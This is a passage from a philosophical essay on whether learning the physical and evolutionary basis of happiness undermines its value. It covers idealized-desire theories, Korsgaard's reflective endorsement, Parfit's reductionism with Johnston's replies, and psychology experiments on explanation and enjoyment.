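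Railton's own version replaces the transformed person with an adviser. Ruth's good is what a fully informed version of her would want the actual Ruth to want, given her circumstances and tastes. This adviser can find the sea dull and still want Ruth to live beside it. Likewise, the diner's adviser can be sick of dinner parties and still want the diner to enjoy his, because the diner doesn't spend dinner thinking about intestines. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used a related idea in a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition.

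The defender can also weaken the requirement of full information. To compare the job by the sea with the job inland, Ruth needs only the information that bears on the choice, not knowledge of what every possible life is like. She already trusts better-informed versions of herself in small matters. If she wonders whether to take up the cello, for example, she gives some weight to what she would want after a year of lessons.

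These replies answer Sobel's objection better than Rosati's. An adviser who no longer cares about happiness may see no reason to want it for Ruth. If she does want it because it is good for Ruth, the theory relies on the fact it was meant to explain. If she wants it only because she likes cheerful people, Ruth can still ask why that should count.

A more cautious defender would say that information discredits a desire only when it corrects an error. That gives the right result for the woman afraid of dogs, the diner and Ruth, and it returns to something close to Hume's view. But nobody can then carry out the test just by watching what happens to a desire. They must first decide which changes were corrections, and Brandt had hoped that observation would make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

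Raibley prefers a theory on which a person's welfare consists in realizing her values, meaning the things she cares about for their own sake and identifies with. He too sets a knowledge condition, saying that people don't really value a thing if they are ignorant of its true nature. This condition can't be very demanding. If the true nature of happiness included its physical basis, nobody before modern neuroscience would have valued happiness, and Mill would have been wrong to think he had spent his youth pursuing it.

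### Explaining a motive and justifying it

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from a problem about morality that resembles Ruth's problem about happiness. In her example, an honest man is about to give up what he most wants because morality requires it, when someone tells him that politicians invented morality to keep their human cattle in line. Korsgaard takes this explanation from the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville. She grants that it could be a reasonable account of how moral practices arose, but says it would still be seriously defective because our commitment to morality would not survive believing it. The man wanted to know what justifies morality's claim on him, and the story about politicians explains why he feels that claim without giving him a reason to obey it.

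Learning his story also gives the man a reason to disobey, because he finds out that other people are using him for purposes he doesn't share. Ruth's evolutionary story, like his, fails to justify a motive. According to that story, she enjoys company because such enjoyment helped her ancestors leave descendants. But evolution has no purposes and isn't using her for anything, so she is free to enjoy company without caring how many descendants she leaves.

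Korsgaard thinks the need for justification comes from the structure of the human mind. Other animals act on their desires, but a human being can step back from a desire by turning her attention to it, and she must then decide whether it is a reason to act. To call it a reason, in Korsgaard's view, is to say that it has passed this scrutiny. In the general method she calls "reflective endorsement", we learn the true account of where a motive comes from and then ask whether we still have reason to accept its claims. The method requires the person to make a decision, so it is not enough that the motive persists.

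Korsgaard finds an early form of the method in Hume. At the end of the first book of the *Treatise*, Hume uses the understanding to examine its own workings and loses confidence in them. At the end of the third, he uses the moral sense to judge its origin in sympathy and approves of what he finds. Korsgaard takes him to mean that a faculty has authority if its verdict on itself is favourable. The enjoyment of life might also pass this test, since many people are delighted to learn how their enjoyment works. But a capacity for malice might pass too. Hume's predecessor Francis Hutcheson pointed out that we can also judge one part of our nature from the viewpoint of another, such as our concern for other people or for ourselves. He denied that anyone can ask whether something is good from outside all these viewpoints.

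The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested judging a set of values by whether human beings flourish when they live by it. Korsgaard illustrates this with old ideals of masculinity and femininity. People who abandoned these ideals complained that living by them stunted everyone's growth; they didn't usually argue that the ideals were false. Ruth could have a reason of this kind to care less about happiness. If she kept refusing difficult work and difficult friends to protect her good moods, she might notice that her life had become small. She would have learned this from looking at her life, not from the neuroscience course.

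Korsgaard's best example for Ruth's purposes is a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. After the client dies, she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy it without anyone knowing, but the thought fills her with disapproval of herself. She has read Hume, though, and believes that she disapproves of unjust acts only because such acts *usually* do harm. This one would do none, so she now regards her disapproval as badly founded in this case and would get rid of it if she could.

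The explanation undermines the lawyer's feeling by showing that the usual ground for it is missing. Ruth doesn't value happiness as a sign of something else, so no account of what usually accompanies happiness can undermine its value to her in the same way.

Korsgaard thinks the lawyer can't stop reflecting there. Once the lawyer has set aside her disapproval, she is inclined to do whatever will be useful, and she can ask whether *that* inclination is a reason. This leads Korsgaard to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that we must test every motive separately, by asking whether we could will the principle of acting on it as a law. Such a principle joins an act to a purpose. Korsgaard compares keeping my own weapon because I want it, refusing to return yours because I want it, and refusing to return yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. The second has the same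 purpose as the first and the same act as the third, but only the second is bad, because of how its act and purpose fit together.

Ruth's principle might be "I will take the worse-paid job because living by the sea makes me happy". She could easily will that everyone be free to act on it, but she could not will the same for "I will abandon my sick brother because his company depresses me". The same mechanism produces her happiness in both cases, but it is not part of either principle, so it makes no difference to the outcome.

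Ruth could still ask why she should care about the needs of a creature like herself. Korsgaard replies that we can't act without reasons, that our reasons depend on our valuing ourselves as human beings, and that our humanity depends in turn on our animal nature. A person who placed no value on her animal nature could therefore value nothing. If this is right, Ruth can't dismiss happiness merely because it is an animal response. But the argument may show that she must *treat* her nature as valuable in order to act, but not that it *is* valuable. Valuing her animal nature as a whole also doesn't commit her to valuing every part of it, since spite may be one of those parts.

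### Korsgaard on pain

Pain seems to be the clearest case of a feeling that needs no further justification. Thomas Nagel, whose view Korsgaard opposes, thought it self-evident that being in pain gives a person a reason to change her situation. Utilitarians have often said the same of pleasure. They think these feelings are natural facts that are already values, and that ethics can be built on them. If they are right, Ruth only needs to notice how happiness feels to see that it is valuable.

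Korsgaard denies this. When we are in pain we have sensations of a certain character, but she thinks that their painfulness consists in our inclination to fight them. She gives three arguments:

- Nausea, migraine, cramps and pinpricks feel very different, so a shared sensation can't be what makes us call them all pains.
- We also speak of grief and disappointment as painful. What they share with a burn is an urge to resist, directed in their case at the world.
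- It helps to lie down or take a tranquillizer, although in her view this leaves the sensations as they were.

"Pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it", she writes.

The last argument is weaker than the others, because relaxing may well change the sensation. Ruth could also object that Korsgaard has the order wrong, and that we fight these sensations because they hurt. Korsgaard answers that in some cases biology made us fight them, since pain could not otherwise protect us. That explains how we could have the urge even if the sensations weren't already horrible, but it doesn't prove that they weren't.

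She then argues that pain is the perception of a reason, not a reason itself. A hungry animal has a reason to eat because it will die if it doesn't, and its discomfort is how it perceives this threat. The theory doesn't easily explain pains that signal no threat. A migraine usually isn't dangerous, but most people think the sufferer has an excellent reason to want it gone simply because it is awful.

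Korsgaard says little about pleasure, but a parallel account is easy to construct. The pleasantness of Ruth's walk would consist in her welcoming the sensations and wanting them to go on, and it would also be her perception that something was good for her. The rats that liked the same sugar more after a brain injection fit the first claim, since their pleasure changed while the sugar did not. The second claim would unsettle Ruth more than any fact about nerve cells. If pleasure is the perception of a reason, then the thing worth having is whatever she perceives, perhaps health or company, and happiness is valuable largely as a guide to it. A defender of happiness can reply, as the migraine sufferer does, that the feeling matters even when it is a guide to nothing.

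### When feeling and approval come apart

Suppose Ruth knows the relevant facts and has thought about them as carefully as any of these philosophers could ask. She might still desire happiness without approving of that desire, or approve of the desire without having it.

| Whose test | The desire fades, but she still approves of it | The desire remains, but she no longer approves of it |
|---|---|---|
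| Frankfurt | She lacks a desire that she would like to have. | The desire moves her like an outside force. |
| Brandt | The desire was irrational. | The desire is rational. |
| David Lewis | Happiness is still a value, provided that she wants to desire it. | Happiness is not a value, if people like her would all respond as she has. |
| Korsgaard | She can still have reason to seek happiness and to try to recover the desire. | The desire has lost its authority, though it may still move her. |

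Brandt disagrees with Lewis and Korsgaard in both columns because he considers only whether the desire is present. The case in the left-hand column supports his opponents. Severe depression can remove a man's desire to be happy, and he may want that desire back more than anything. If it vanished while the man was dwelling on the facts of his illness, Brandt would have to call the desire irrational. But it would be both mistaken and cruel to tell the man he had discovered that happiness was not worth wanting.

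The right-hand column is closer to Ruth's own position, since her walks feel as good as ever and her goal has come to seem arbitrary. Brandt's answer has some merit there, because approval, like desire, can be lost for bad reasons. The diner might become so disgusted that he no longer even *wishes* he enjoyed company, and Lewis's test would then go wrong in the same way as Brandt's. Korsgaard can ask why the approval was lost. Her lawyer's answer was that the harm that normally makes injustice bad was absent. Ruth would have to answer that an output of a physical process is not worth having for its own sake, and she has not yet found a reason to believe that.

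## 1981 to 2008: whether a thing keeps its value when reduced to its parts

Ruth might try to support premise 2 of the argument from mechanism by looking at the parts of the process that produces her happiness. A signal passing from one nerve cell to the next doesn't seem worth having for its own sake, and neither do a million such signals. If her happiness consists only of these signals, it is hard to see where its value could come from.

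Scientists have often answered similar worries by describing how much they enjoy the things they explain. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 BBC television interview, Feynman recalls an artist friend who would hold up a flower and complain that a scientist takes it apart until it becomes dull. Feynman thought he could see the beauty his friend saw, and said that scientific knowledge only adds to the awe of a flower: "I don't understand how it subtracts." He could also imagine the flower's cells and their complicated actions, which he found beautiful too. He knew that flowers evolved their colours to attract insects, so insects must be able to see colour, and this made him wonder whether simpler animals have an aesthetic sense.

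The biologist Richard Dawkins made the same case against Keats in a televised lecture, *Science, Delusion and the Appetite for Wonder* (1996). He argued that mysteries don't lose their poetry when solved, because the solution is often more beautiful than the puzzle and uncovers a deeper mystery. Splitting the rainbow into wavelengths led to Maxwell's equations and eventually to special relativity. Dawkins expanded the lecture's theme in *Unweaving the Rainbow* (1998), whose first chapter, "The Anaesthetic of Familiarity", suggests familiarity as another possible cause of the dullness Keats complained of. Ruth's walks, for example, might begin to bore her because she has taken the same one 500 times.

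Feynman's testimony is good evidence against his friend's view, since one person who finds a dissected flower exciting shows that it need not be dull. It helps Ruth less, because the knowledge gave Feynman more pleasure and she wants to know whether pleasure is worth having. Finding a process beautiful also doesn't show that its result is good. A pathologist may marvel at how a tumour acquires its own blood supply and still wish her patient didn't have the tumour. The processes behind a bad mood are presumably as intricate as those behind a good one, so their beauty can't be a reason to prefer the good mood.

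In the same interview, Feynman describes a case where analysis did take something away. When he was a boy, his father showed him a newspaper picture of people bowing to the Pope. His father said that the Pope eats dinner and goes to the bathroom like anyone else, and that people were bowing only because of his position and uniform. His father was in the uniform business, so he knew that a man is the same with the uniform off. As an adult, Feynman disliked honours, explaining that "honors is epaulettes". The lesson could weaken his respect because respect for a uniform usually includes a belief that its wearer is special, whereas his pleasure in the flower included no such belief for science to correct.

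Just before Keats says that philosophy will unweave a rainbow, he says that it will "empty the haunted air, and gnomed mine." In a 2008 essay on these lines, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that science explained the rainbow, which is still there, but explained the gnomes *away*. A miner who blamed gnomes for the knocking in the walls might learn that the timbers were shifting, and would then have no reason to believe in gnomes.

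Like the rainbow, happiness still exists after it has been explained, unless it turns out that nobody has pleasant feelings. But this doesn't settle whether happiness deserves to be valued, because worthless and harmful things, such as kidney stones, also still exist after being explained. To show that happiness loses its value, a critic needs a principle about how a thing's importance depends on what it consists of, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit defended one.

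### Parfit's Argument from Below

Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995) is about persons, not happiness. Most people have a special concern for one future person, and would say they care because that person will be them. Parfit denies that being the same person is what matters.

He begins from his view, which he calls Reductionism, that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and the occurrence of thoughts, experiences and other events. He compares a person to a bronze statue. The statue is real, and it isn't the same thing as the lump of bronze, because melting it down destroys the statue but not the bronze. But it doesn't exist separately from the bronze, as a soul might exist separately from a body.

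Suppose all of Parfit's brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him, and surgeons can replace them with healthy copies. They might do this in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of his brain and inserting copies of that part. His brain would continue to exist, as a wooden ship does when its crew replaces a few planks in every port. Or they might remove all the old cells before inserting any new ones, in which case his brain would cease to exist and his body would get a new one. If survival requires keeping the same brain, he would survive the first procedure but not the second.

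Yet the person who wakes up has the same new cells either way and is psychologically just like Parfit. The treatments differ only in whether the surgeons alternate between removing old cells and inserting new ones or remove all the old cells first. Parfit thinks this difference can't matter in itself. Because his ceasing to exist would consist only in this difference, he concludes that it would not matter either.

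His principle is that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those others can matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who rejects this reasoning, calls it an Argument from Below. A critic of happiness could use the same principle:

1. The fact that Ruth is happy just consists in facts about activity in her brain.
2. If one fact just consists in certain others, only those others can matter.
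3. The facts about activity in her brain do not matter in themselves.
4. So the fact that Ruth is happy does not matter.

Step 3 is easy to accept for a bad reason. "Some cells in the ventral pallidum are firing" sounds unimportant because it leaves out most of what is going on. If Ruth's happiness is identical to the activity in her brain, then saying that the activity doesn't matter is saying that her happiness doesn't matter, and step 3 assumes the conclusion. The argument has a better chance if happiness is related to brain activity as the statue is related to the bronze, because we can then ask whether the activity alone matters.

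Parfit's principle can also defend happiness against some doubts. He imagines people who call a choice "free" only until they discover what caused it, and observes that this difference couldn't affect whether anyone deserves punishment. Ruth might similarly think of a good mood as "genuine" until she learns its cause and as "just chemistry" afterwards, though the mood had a cause all along and feels the same. If the loss of genuineness consists only in her having attended some lectures, and this doesn't change what the mood is worth, then the loss of genuineness doesn't change it either.

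The principle is controversial even where Parfit applies it. In *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival*, Olson denies that Reductionism implies that identity is unimportant. He thinks Parfit's arguments depend instead on a far more contentious assumption that Parfit never mentions, a generous view of which material things exist. If Olson is right, learning that persons consist of something else does not by itself show that their survival is unimportant, and we should not expect the corresponding discovery about happiness to show that happiness is unimportant either.

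### Johnston's reply

In "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves", Johnston replies that importance can also pass from a whole to its parts. Parfit illustrates the disagreement with a patient whose brain damage has left her permanently unconscious. Her being alive just consists in her heart and other organs still working. Parfit thinks that if it isn't good for her or anyone else that these organs are working, it doesn't matter that she is alive. Someone who reasoned like Johnston could say that being alive is good, and that her heartbeat is good because it constitutes her being alive. Johnston calls this an Argument from Above.

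Many people will agree with Parfit about this patient, especially if she had asked doctors to stop her heart in such circumstances, but it is much less natural to agree with him about happiness. Most of us think it matters whether someone is happy, and we are willing to say that activity in her brain matters for that reason, without first checking whether the activity is important in itself.

Johnston's other objection applies whichever example we choose. If everything is physical, he says, then all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles. None of those facts matters in itself, since nobody cares for its own sake where an electron is. Parfit's principle then implies that nothing matters. Ruth's happiness would be worthless, but so would her brother's health and the knowledge she gained from her course. Johnston offers this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that a principle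 must be false because it has an absurd consequence. A critic who accepted the consequence would face the difficulty C. S. Lewis described, since he would have no grounds left for telling Ruth to give up happiness.

The reductio shows that if anything matters at all, a thing can matter even if its smallest parts don't. It doesn't show which things matter. A heap of gravel is also made of particles, but that doesn't make it valuable. The Argument from Above doesn't show which things matter either, because it assumes that the whole is good, and in Ruth's case that assumption is in doubt. Johnston's arguments therefore allow her to value happiness, but they would not persuade her to start.

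### Whether happiness is only a matter of description

Parfit answers the objection about particles by limiting his principle. He agrees that the lowest-level facts are not always the ones that matter. He meant the principle to apply only when the higher-level fact is "merely conceptual", so that someone who already knows the lower-level facts learns nothing more about the world from it.

Suppose you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and someone tells you that there is a copse on the hill. You learn what people call such a group of trees, but nothing new about the hill. Feynman's father similarly said that you can learn a bird's name in every language and know only about people and what they call it. Parfit writes that "what matters is reality, not how it is described", so for him, someone who cared about the copse but not about trees growing together would be caring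 about a word.

Parfit thinks personal identity is like the copse. Once we know what happened to a man's brain, body and mental life, and have no false beliefs about what persons are, the only question left is whether it is correct to call the survivor the same person. By contrast, someone who knew how every particle in a woman's body moved and understood all our concepts still couldn't work out everything about her.

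The four-step argument therefore depends on whether happiness is more like a copse, so that someone who knew all about Ruth's nerve cells and understood the word "happy" would thereby know whether she was happy. Parfit doesn't discuss happiness in this connection, but he discusses pain in two examples.

In one, scientists know everything about the behaviour and nervous system of a creature very unlike us, perhaps an insect. It wriggles after an injury, and they ask whether it is in great pain or is like a machine that feels nothing. Parfit finds it incredible that this could be a question about words. He thinks these are two different possibilities, and that the scientists don't know which is real.

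In the other, Parfit knows that he will be seasick while crossing the English Channel, as he always is, and wonders whether seasickness counts as "pain". He already knows what he will feel, so he is asking only how to describe it. The seasickness matters just as much whether or not he can call it pain.

Happiness, in the sense of pleasant feeling, seems to be like the insect's pain. If Ruth's brother had a complete record of her brain activity during a walk and asked whether she was enjoying herself, he would want to know whether she had a pleasant feeling, which he could not learn from a dictionary definition of what to call the activity. So Parfit's principle, with the limit he gives it, doesn't apply to happiness, and the argument fails at step 2.

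Parfit also reduces persons no further than their experiences. He says that a person's existence consists in facts that include thoughts and experiences, and that a Reductionist may even be a dualist, who denies that experiences are merely changes in the brain. Facts about how a person feels are therefore among those to which he transfers importance. Someone who accepts his argument may care less whether a future person will be her, but she has no new reason to care less whether that person will be happy.

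A materialist can accept the insect example, because Parfit's limit concerns what we can work out from a description and our concepts. She might object that if pain is nothing but activity in a nervous system, a complete description of the insect's nervous system leaves only one possibility open. That could be true even if we couldn't work out which possibility it was. To learn that opioids play a part in people's pleasure, researchers had to block their effects in volunteers and ask what the volunteers felt. A materialist can hold that the feeling consists of brain activity and still agree that nobody could have discovered this by reflecting on the word "pleasure".

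A more difficult objection comes from Parfit's later work. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) describes his Reductionism as a claim about what persons are, not about what the word "person" means. He now says that our concept of a person leaves open whether Reductionism is true. So when we learned that we don't have souls whose survival is all or nothing, we discovered something about the world, not about language. A critic could say that the physical basis of happiness will be the same sort of discovery, and that once Ruth's brother has no false beliefs about what happiness is, he too will be able to tell from the record whether she was happy.

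But the brother needs more here than in the case of persons. To accept Parfit's view of identity, he has to drop his belief in souls, and then nothing about the surgery remains for him to discover. To read happiness from the record of Ruth's brain, he has to learn which activity goes with which feeling, and he could correct all his mistakes about happiness without learning this. Parfit says only that the relation he has in mind is close and "partly conceptual", so its exact limit is unclear, but a link that scientists must establish by experiment seems to fall outside it.

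Parfit's principle would apply to happiness on a theory like Gilbert Ryle's, which equates enjoying a walk with walking attentively and willingly. If we knew that Ruth was walking in this way, saying that she was enjoying herself would only describe the same fact in other words. Under the principle, we should then ask whether walking in this way matters in itself. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter unless the walk also *feels* good has a reason to doubt Ryle's theory, but not yet a reason to doubt the value of happiness.

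Some facts about happiness are like the copse. Suppose Ruth records how she feels every hour for a year and then asks whether it was a happy year. If she knows how each hour felt, she may only be asking how many pleasant hours a "happy year" requires. Or she may feel calm and a little sleepy on a quiet evening and wonder whether this is happiness or mere contentment. She is like Parfit on the boat, since she knows how she feels and is choosing a word for it. Parfit's argument gives her a reason not to care for its own sake whether she qualifies as a happy person. How the hours felt can still matter, and perhaps their order can too, since a year that goes from bad to good differs from one that goes from good to bad in more than its description.

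### Why the value seems to go missing

If happiness can keep its value when reduced to its parts, we need another explanation of why a description of nerve cells makes it seem worthless. The simplest explanation is that the description doesn't mention value, just as Euclid, in Hume's example, describes the circle without mentioning its beauty.

The impression may also come from the way we think about value. *Resisting Reductive Realism* (Laskowski 2020) examines why so many philosophers find it incredible that goodness could consist of anything more basic. When Laskowski told the director of his graduate programme that he was defending such a view, the director replied, "That's crazy." David Enoch writes that normative facts, such as facts about what is good and what we have reason to do, are "just too different" from natural ones. Laskowski asks readers to compare the claim that for an action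 to be good is for it to maximize pleasure with a chemist's account of what alcohol is. People tend to resist the claim about goodness in a way that they don't resist the claim about alcohol.

Mark Schroeder suggested that philosophers resist reduction because they have not seen a plausible one worked out in detail. Laskowski thinks they resist before considering any particular reduction. Enoch, for example, suggests that the denial of any such reduction may be something a theory of ethics has to accommodate, which would count against even reductions that nobody has thought of yet. Laskowski proposes a psychological explanation, which is that when we use a concept such as *good*, we draw both on our capacity to represent facts and on attitudes such as desires. A purely scientific description need not engage those attitudes, so it can seem to be about something else even when it isn't. Laskowski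 is sympathetic to reduction but says he feels the incredulity himself.

Laskowski is concerned with reductions of value, and Ruth's course dealt only with happiness, but his proposal suggests what may have happened to her on the beach. Part of thinking "this is lovely" is being drawn to the walk. Thinking about opioid receptors doesn't involve being drawn to it, even if the two thoughts are about the same event. She would notice this difference whether or not the event had any value, so it isn't evidence that the value has gone or that it was ever there.

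A new description can sometimes change our feelings for a good reason. Parfit found it depressing that he would be dead in a few years. He then restated this as the fact that, after a certain time, no thoughts or experiences would be directly caused by this brain or connected in certain ways with his present experiences. Described this way, he writes, "my death seems to disappear". He thought the comfort was justified because the ordinary way of thinking about death encourages a false belief that our continued existence is something deep and separate from such connections. Unlike a list of firing nerve cells, his restatement still mentions experiences.

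Ruth can test her reaction by describing something unpleasant in the same way. The next time she has a toothache, she can picture the inflamed nerve and the signals travelling to her brain, and ask whether the pain still matters. If she still wants a dentist, she doesn't believe that a feeling is unimportant because it consists of signals between cells. She might still think that pain matters and pleasure doesn't, but she would need a reason other than pleasure's basis in the brain, because pain has one too.

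## 1991 to 2026: experiments on explanation and enjoyment

An explanation of happiness might make Ruth less happy even if it gives her no reason to value happiness less. Mill blamed his habit of analysis for something like this, but his only evidence was his own case. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people enjoy a thing less after analysing it or making sense of it. Most involve small pleasures, such as jam, posters and free gifts.

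### Giving reasons for a preference

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed with the experts less than students who had not. A second study, of 243 students choosing courses, had a similar result. But preferring a jam the experts dislike isn't a mistake if the student goes on enjoying it.

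Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let people judge their own choices. They showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". They asked 22 of the women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 to write about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters on a nine-point scale. The experimenter then said the study was over and left each woman alone to choose a poster to take home.

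Of the 21 women who had written about their studies, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. Those who had given reasons also rated the Monet lower on average (6.6 against 7.5) and a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon much higher (6.2 against 3.9).

At the end of the semester, another experimenter reached 40 of the women by phone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Averaged over these measures, the women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. This is a moderate effect, but the sample was small.

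Wilson and colleagues think that people find it hard to say what is lovely about a Monet and easy to say what is funny about a cat. In their view, the women wrote down what came easily and then adopted the attitude it implied. At the time, they liked their posters as much as the other women liked theirs. A few weeks later they had probably forgotten their reasons, and their old taste returned. If this is right, the women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster should be the least satisfied. These women were the least satisfied, but only six of them were in the follow-up, and they had chosen their own posters, so the comparison is weak.

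In this experiment, the women who gave reasons liked some posters less and others more, with no significant change overall, so it doesn't show that analysis kills enjoyment. Their reasons also seem to have been poor explanations of what had pleased them. If Ruth listed her reasons for and against living by the sea, she could state the lower salary and the damp walls more easily than what she loves about the morning light. She might move inland because of the list and regret it. That would be a good reason to distrust the list, but it has little to do with learning a correct account of how her brain produces pleasure.

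Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which people focused on a feeling without trying to explain it. This did not disrupt their attitudes the way explaining did, and it can even strengthen the feeling.

### Pleasant surprises

In the poster study, people explained their own preferences. Later experiments varied how easily people could explain a pleasant event. *The pleasures of uncertainty* (Wilson, 2005) reports that in three settings, people's good moods lasted longer when the event was harder to make sense of.

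In one experiment described in *Explaining Away* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2008), students in a library received a card with a dollar coin attached. Both versions of the card carried vague phrases such as "The Smile Society" and a line about promoting random acts of kindness. One version also had the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?" above the phrases, which made the phrases look like answers. Five minutes later, a second experimenter asked the students to fill in a short survey. Those whose card had the questions were in a less positive mood.

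In another experiment, people watched a shortened version of *Rudy*, a cheerful film about a real man who achieves his dream of playing football for Notre Dame. They then read two equally happy accounts of his later life. In one he raised a family in the Midwest, and in the other he moved to New York and became a community speaker. The experimenters told some people which account was true and left the others uncertain. Everyone rated how happy, pleased and cheerful they felt on a 21-point scale, did an unrelated task for five minutes, and rated their mood again. Both groups felt good right after reading, but five minutes later the uncertain group felt better than the group that had been told. The uncertain group also said they had thought more about the accounts.

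People don't expect this effect. When Wilson and his co-workers described the conditions to others and asked which they would prefer, an overwhelming majority chose certainty. In an interview with Oliver for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*, Daniel Gilbert, one of the experimenters, said that if a dozen roses arrived at your door without a card, you would enjoy the memory for the rest of your life, but you would still want someone to explain them. He suggested that people look for the causes of a good experience partly because they hope to make it happen again. His claim about the roses is a guess. In the library and film experiments, the difference in mood appeared within about five minutes, which isn't evidence that it would last a lifetime.

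The library card is important for Ruth because students who saw the added questions learned no more about the coin than the others did. If their moods faded sooner because the card *seemed* to make sense, they were not responding to a discovery about the coin, let alone a discovery that pleasure is not worth having. In a study with a similar result, people enjoyed film clips more while repeating phrases like "I don't get it" than while repeating phrases like "that makes sense", although both groups saw the same clips and knew the same things about them.

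Wilson, Gilbert and their collaborators ran most of the early experiments, so results from other groups are useful. In *When Uncertainty Brings Pleasure*, Lee and Qiu (2009) found that consumers who had won a lucky draw could feel better for longer if they did not know which prize they had won. Lee and Qiu attribute this to mental imagery, since a winner who doesn't know her prize can picture several.

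Gregory (2021) tested a broader idea, that people savour the present more when the world seems random and unpredictable. In a study of 6,680 people's daily lives, those who perceived more uncertainty showed increases in savouring afterwards. In an experiment with 397 people, those who watched a film that made the world seem uncertain reported stronger intentions to savour. The researchers registered their plan for this experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. But the experiment measured intentions to savour rather than enjoyment, and it did not make anyone uncertain about a particular gift.

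The kind of uncertainty also matters. In the experiments, people usually knew that something good had happened and lacked only the details. A man waiting for an answer to a marriage proposal, by contrast, will think about being refused as well as about the wedding.

### Attend, react, explain, adapt

Wilson and Gilbert drew on these results and on research into how people recover from misfortune to build a general theory of affective adaptation, the weakening of an emotional response after one or more exposures to its cause. In one of their examples, a woman wins first prize in a fiction contest and is thrilled, but within a few days she is only mildly pleased when she thinks about it.

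According to their model, Sarah attends to the news because it matters to her and she does not yet understand it, and she reacts with strong feeling. She then tries to explain the prize, and once she succeeds she adapts, meaning she thinks about it less often and feels less when she does. The model applies equally to bad events. In a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, those who learned they very probably had the gene were upset at first, but after a year their well-being had returned to its earlier level. Those whose tests were inconclusive were worse off after a year than those who had received bad news.

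Wilson and Gilbert use "explain" to mean understanding the "nature, causes, and implications" of an event. Sarah has explained her prize once she has worked out why the judges liked her story and whether she should now think of herself as a writer. She can do this without having heard of opioid receptors, and a neuroscientist who knows all about them may still not know who sent her roses.

Knowing what causes an experience isn't always enough for people to adapt to it, either. Researchers who interviewed people living near a noisy new highway found them slightly more annoyed after sixteen months than after four. The residents presumably knew that lorries cause noise. Wilson and Gilbert suggest that they failed to adapt because the sounds varied and came at unpredictable times. The sea varies too, and a lecture on nerve cells doesn't help Ruth predict what she will find on the beach in the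 morning. Wilson and Gilbert's model therefore gives little reason to expect the lecture to spoil her walks.

A defender of Keats could try to extend the model by suggesting that Ruth used to find her good moods extraordinary, and that classing them as "brain chemistry" may have made them ordinary. Wilson and Gilbert use "explain" broadly enough to allow this. They concede that their definition may be too broad and that nobody can directly measure the process of explaining. They also have more evidence for the effects of uncertainty than for other parts of the model.

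But the extension could equally support the opposite prediction. Ruth left her course with a troubling question about something that matters to her, and she kept thinking about it on the beach. In the model's terms, her happiness is now *less* well explained than before she enrolled. Her uncertainty should then keep her thinking about the subject and prolong whatever feelings go with it. If those feelings are uneasy, she may enjoy her walks less until she settles the question, whichever answer she reaches.

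### When understanding adds to enjoyment

Wilson and Gilbert do not think that understanding always weakens pleasure. A novice who cannot tell a fine Bordeaux from jug wine may, after training, notice flavours she had missed and come to prefer the Bordeaux. A reader who returns to a novel may notice new themes and enjoy it more. In such cases, the person is reacting to something she had not perceived before.

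Experiments with paintings have had less uniform results. Russell (2003), in *Effort After Meaning and the Hedonic Value of Paintings*, found that titles and descriptions made paintings seem more meaningful. This information increased enjoyment when the same people saw the paintings with and without it, but not when one group saw them with it and another group without. Leder, Carbon and Ripsas (2006), in *Entitling Art*, found that titles suggesting an interpretation helped people understand abstract paintings but didn't make them like the paintings more. These studies don't show whether Ruth would enjoy a gallery more after her course, because a title directs the viewer to something in the painting, whereas a fact about the viewer's ventral pallidum does not.

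*Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026) reviews experiments suggesting that the fading of pleasure depends partly on how people think about what they are doing. In one, O'Brien and his team asked some visitors leaving a genetics exhibit at a Chicago museum to predict how much they would enjoy going round again immediately, and had others actually go round again. Those who repeated the tour enjoyed it more than the others had predicted, apparently because they noticed things they had missed. In another, participants played the same game repeatedly, and their enjoyment faded more slowly when their winnings went to a charity of their choice than when they kept the money.

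The charity experiment is more relevant to Ruth, because the game stayed the same and only its meaning changed. If she starts to think of her walk as dosing herself with opioids, it could become dull sooner than if she thinks of it as time by the sea. She might also reverse the effect by changing how she thinks. In a third experiment, people who ate popcorn with chopsticks for the first time enjoyed it more than people who used their fingers, but the advantage had gone by the second round. So a new way of thinking about a pleasure may also lose its effect, and so might the gloomy thought "it's only chemistry".

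### Watching a reaction instead of explaining it

Ruth's experience on the beach may have been more like observing a feeling as something happening in her than like learning a theory. Papies, Barsalou and Custers (2012) studied a version of this in *Mindful Attention Prevents Mindless Impulses*. They taught some participants to observe their reactions to pictures, including pictures of tempting food, as passing mental events. Others looked at the same pictures without this instruction. A reaction-time task then measured everyone's impulse to approach or avoid a food. Participants without the training were quicker to approach the attractive foods, but those with the training did not show this bias.

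The exercise seems similar to Marcus Aurelius's, except that he redescribed the food and these participants attended to their own minds. Their impulse weakened without disgust, since they did not have to picture anything repulsive, as Gibbard's diner did when he thought about digestion.

The task measured an impulse, which is a form of wanting rather than liking. A person who no longer reaches automatically for the chocolate may enjoy it as much when she decides to eat it. If Ruth practised seeing her good moods as passing events, she might stop arranging every weekend around them and still enjoy them when they came. She wouldn't have to believe they were worthless, and the training gives her no evidence that they are.

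### What a direct test would have to separate

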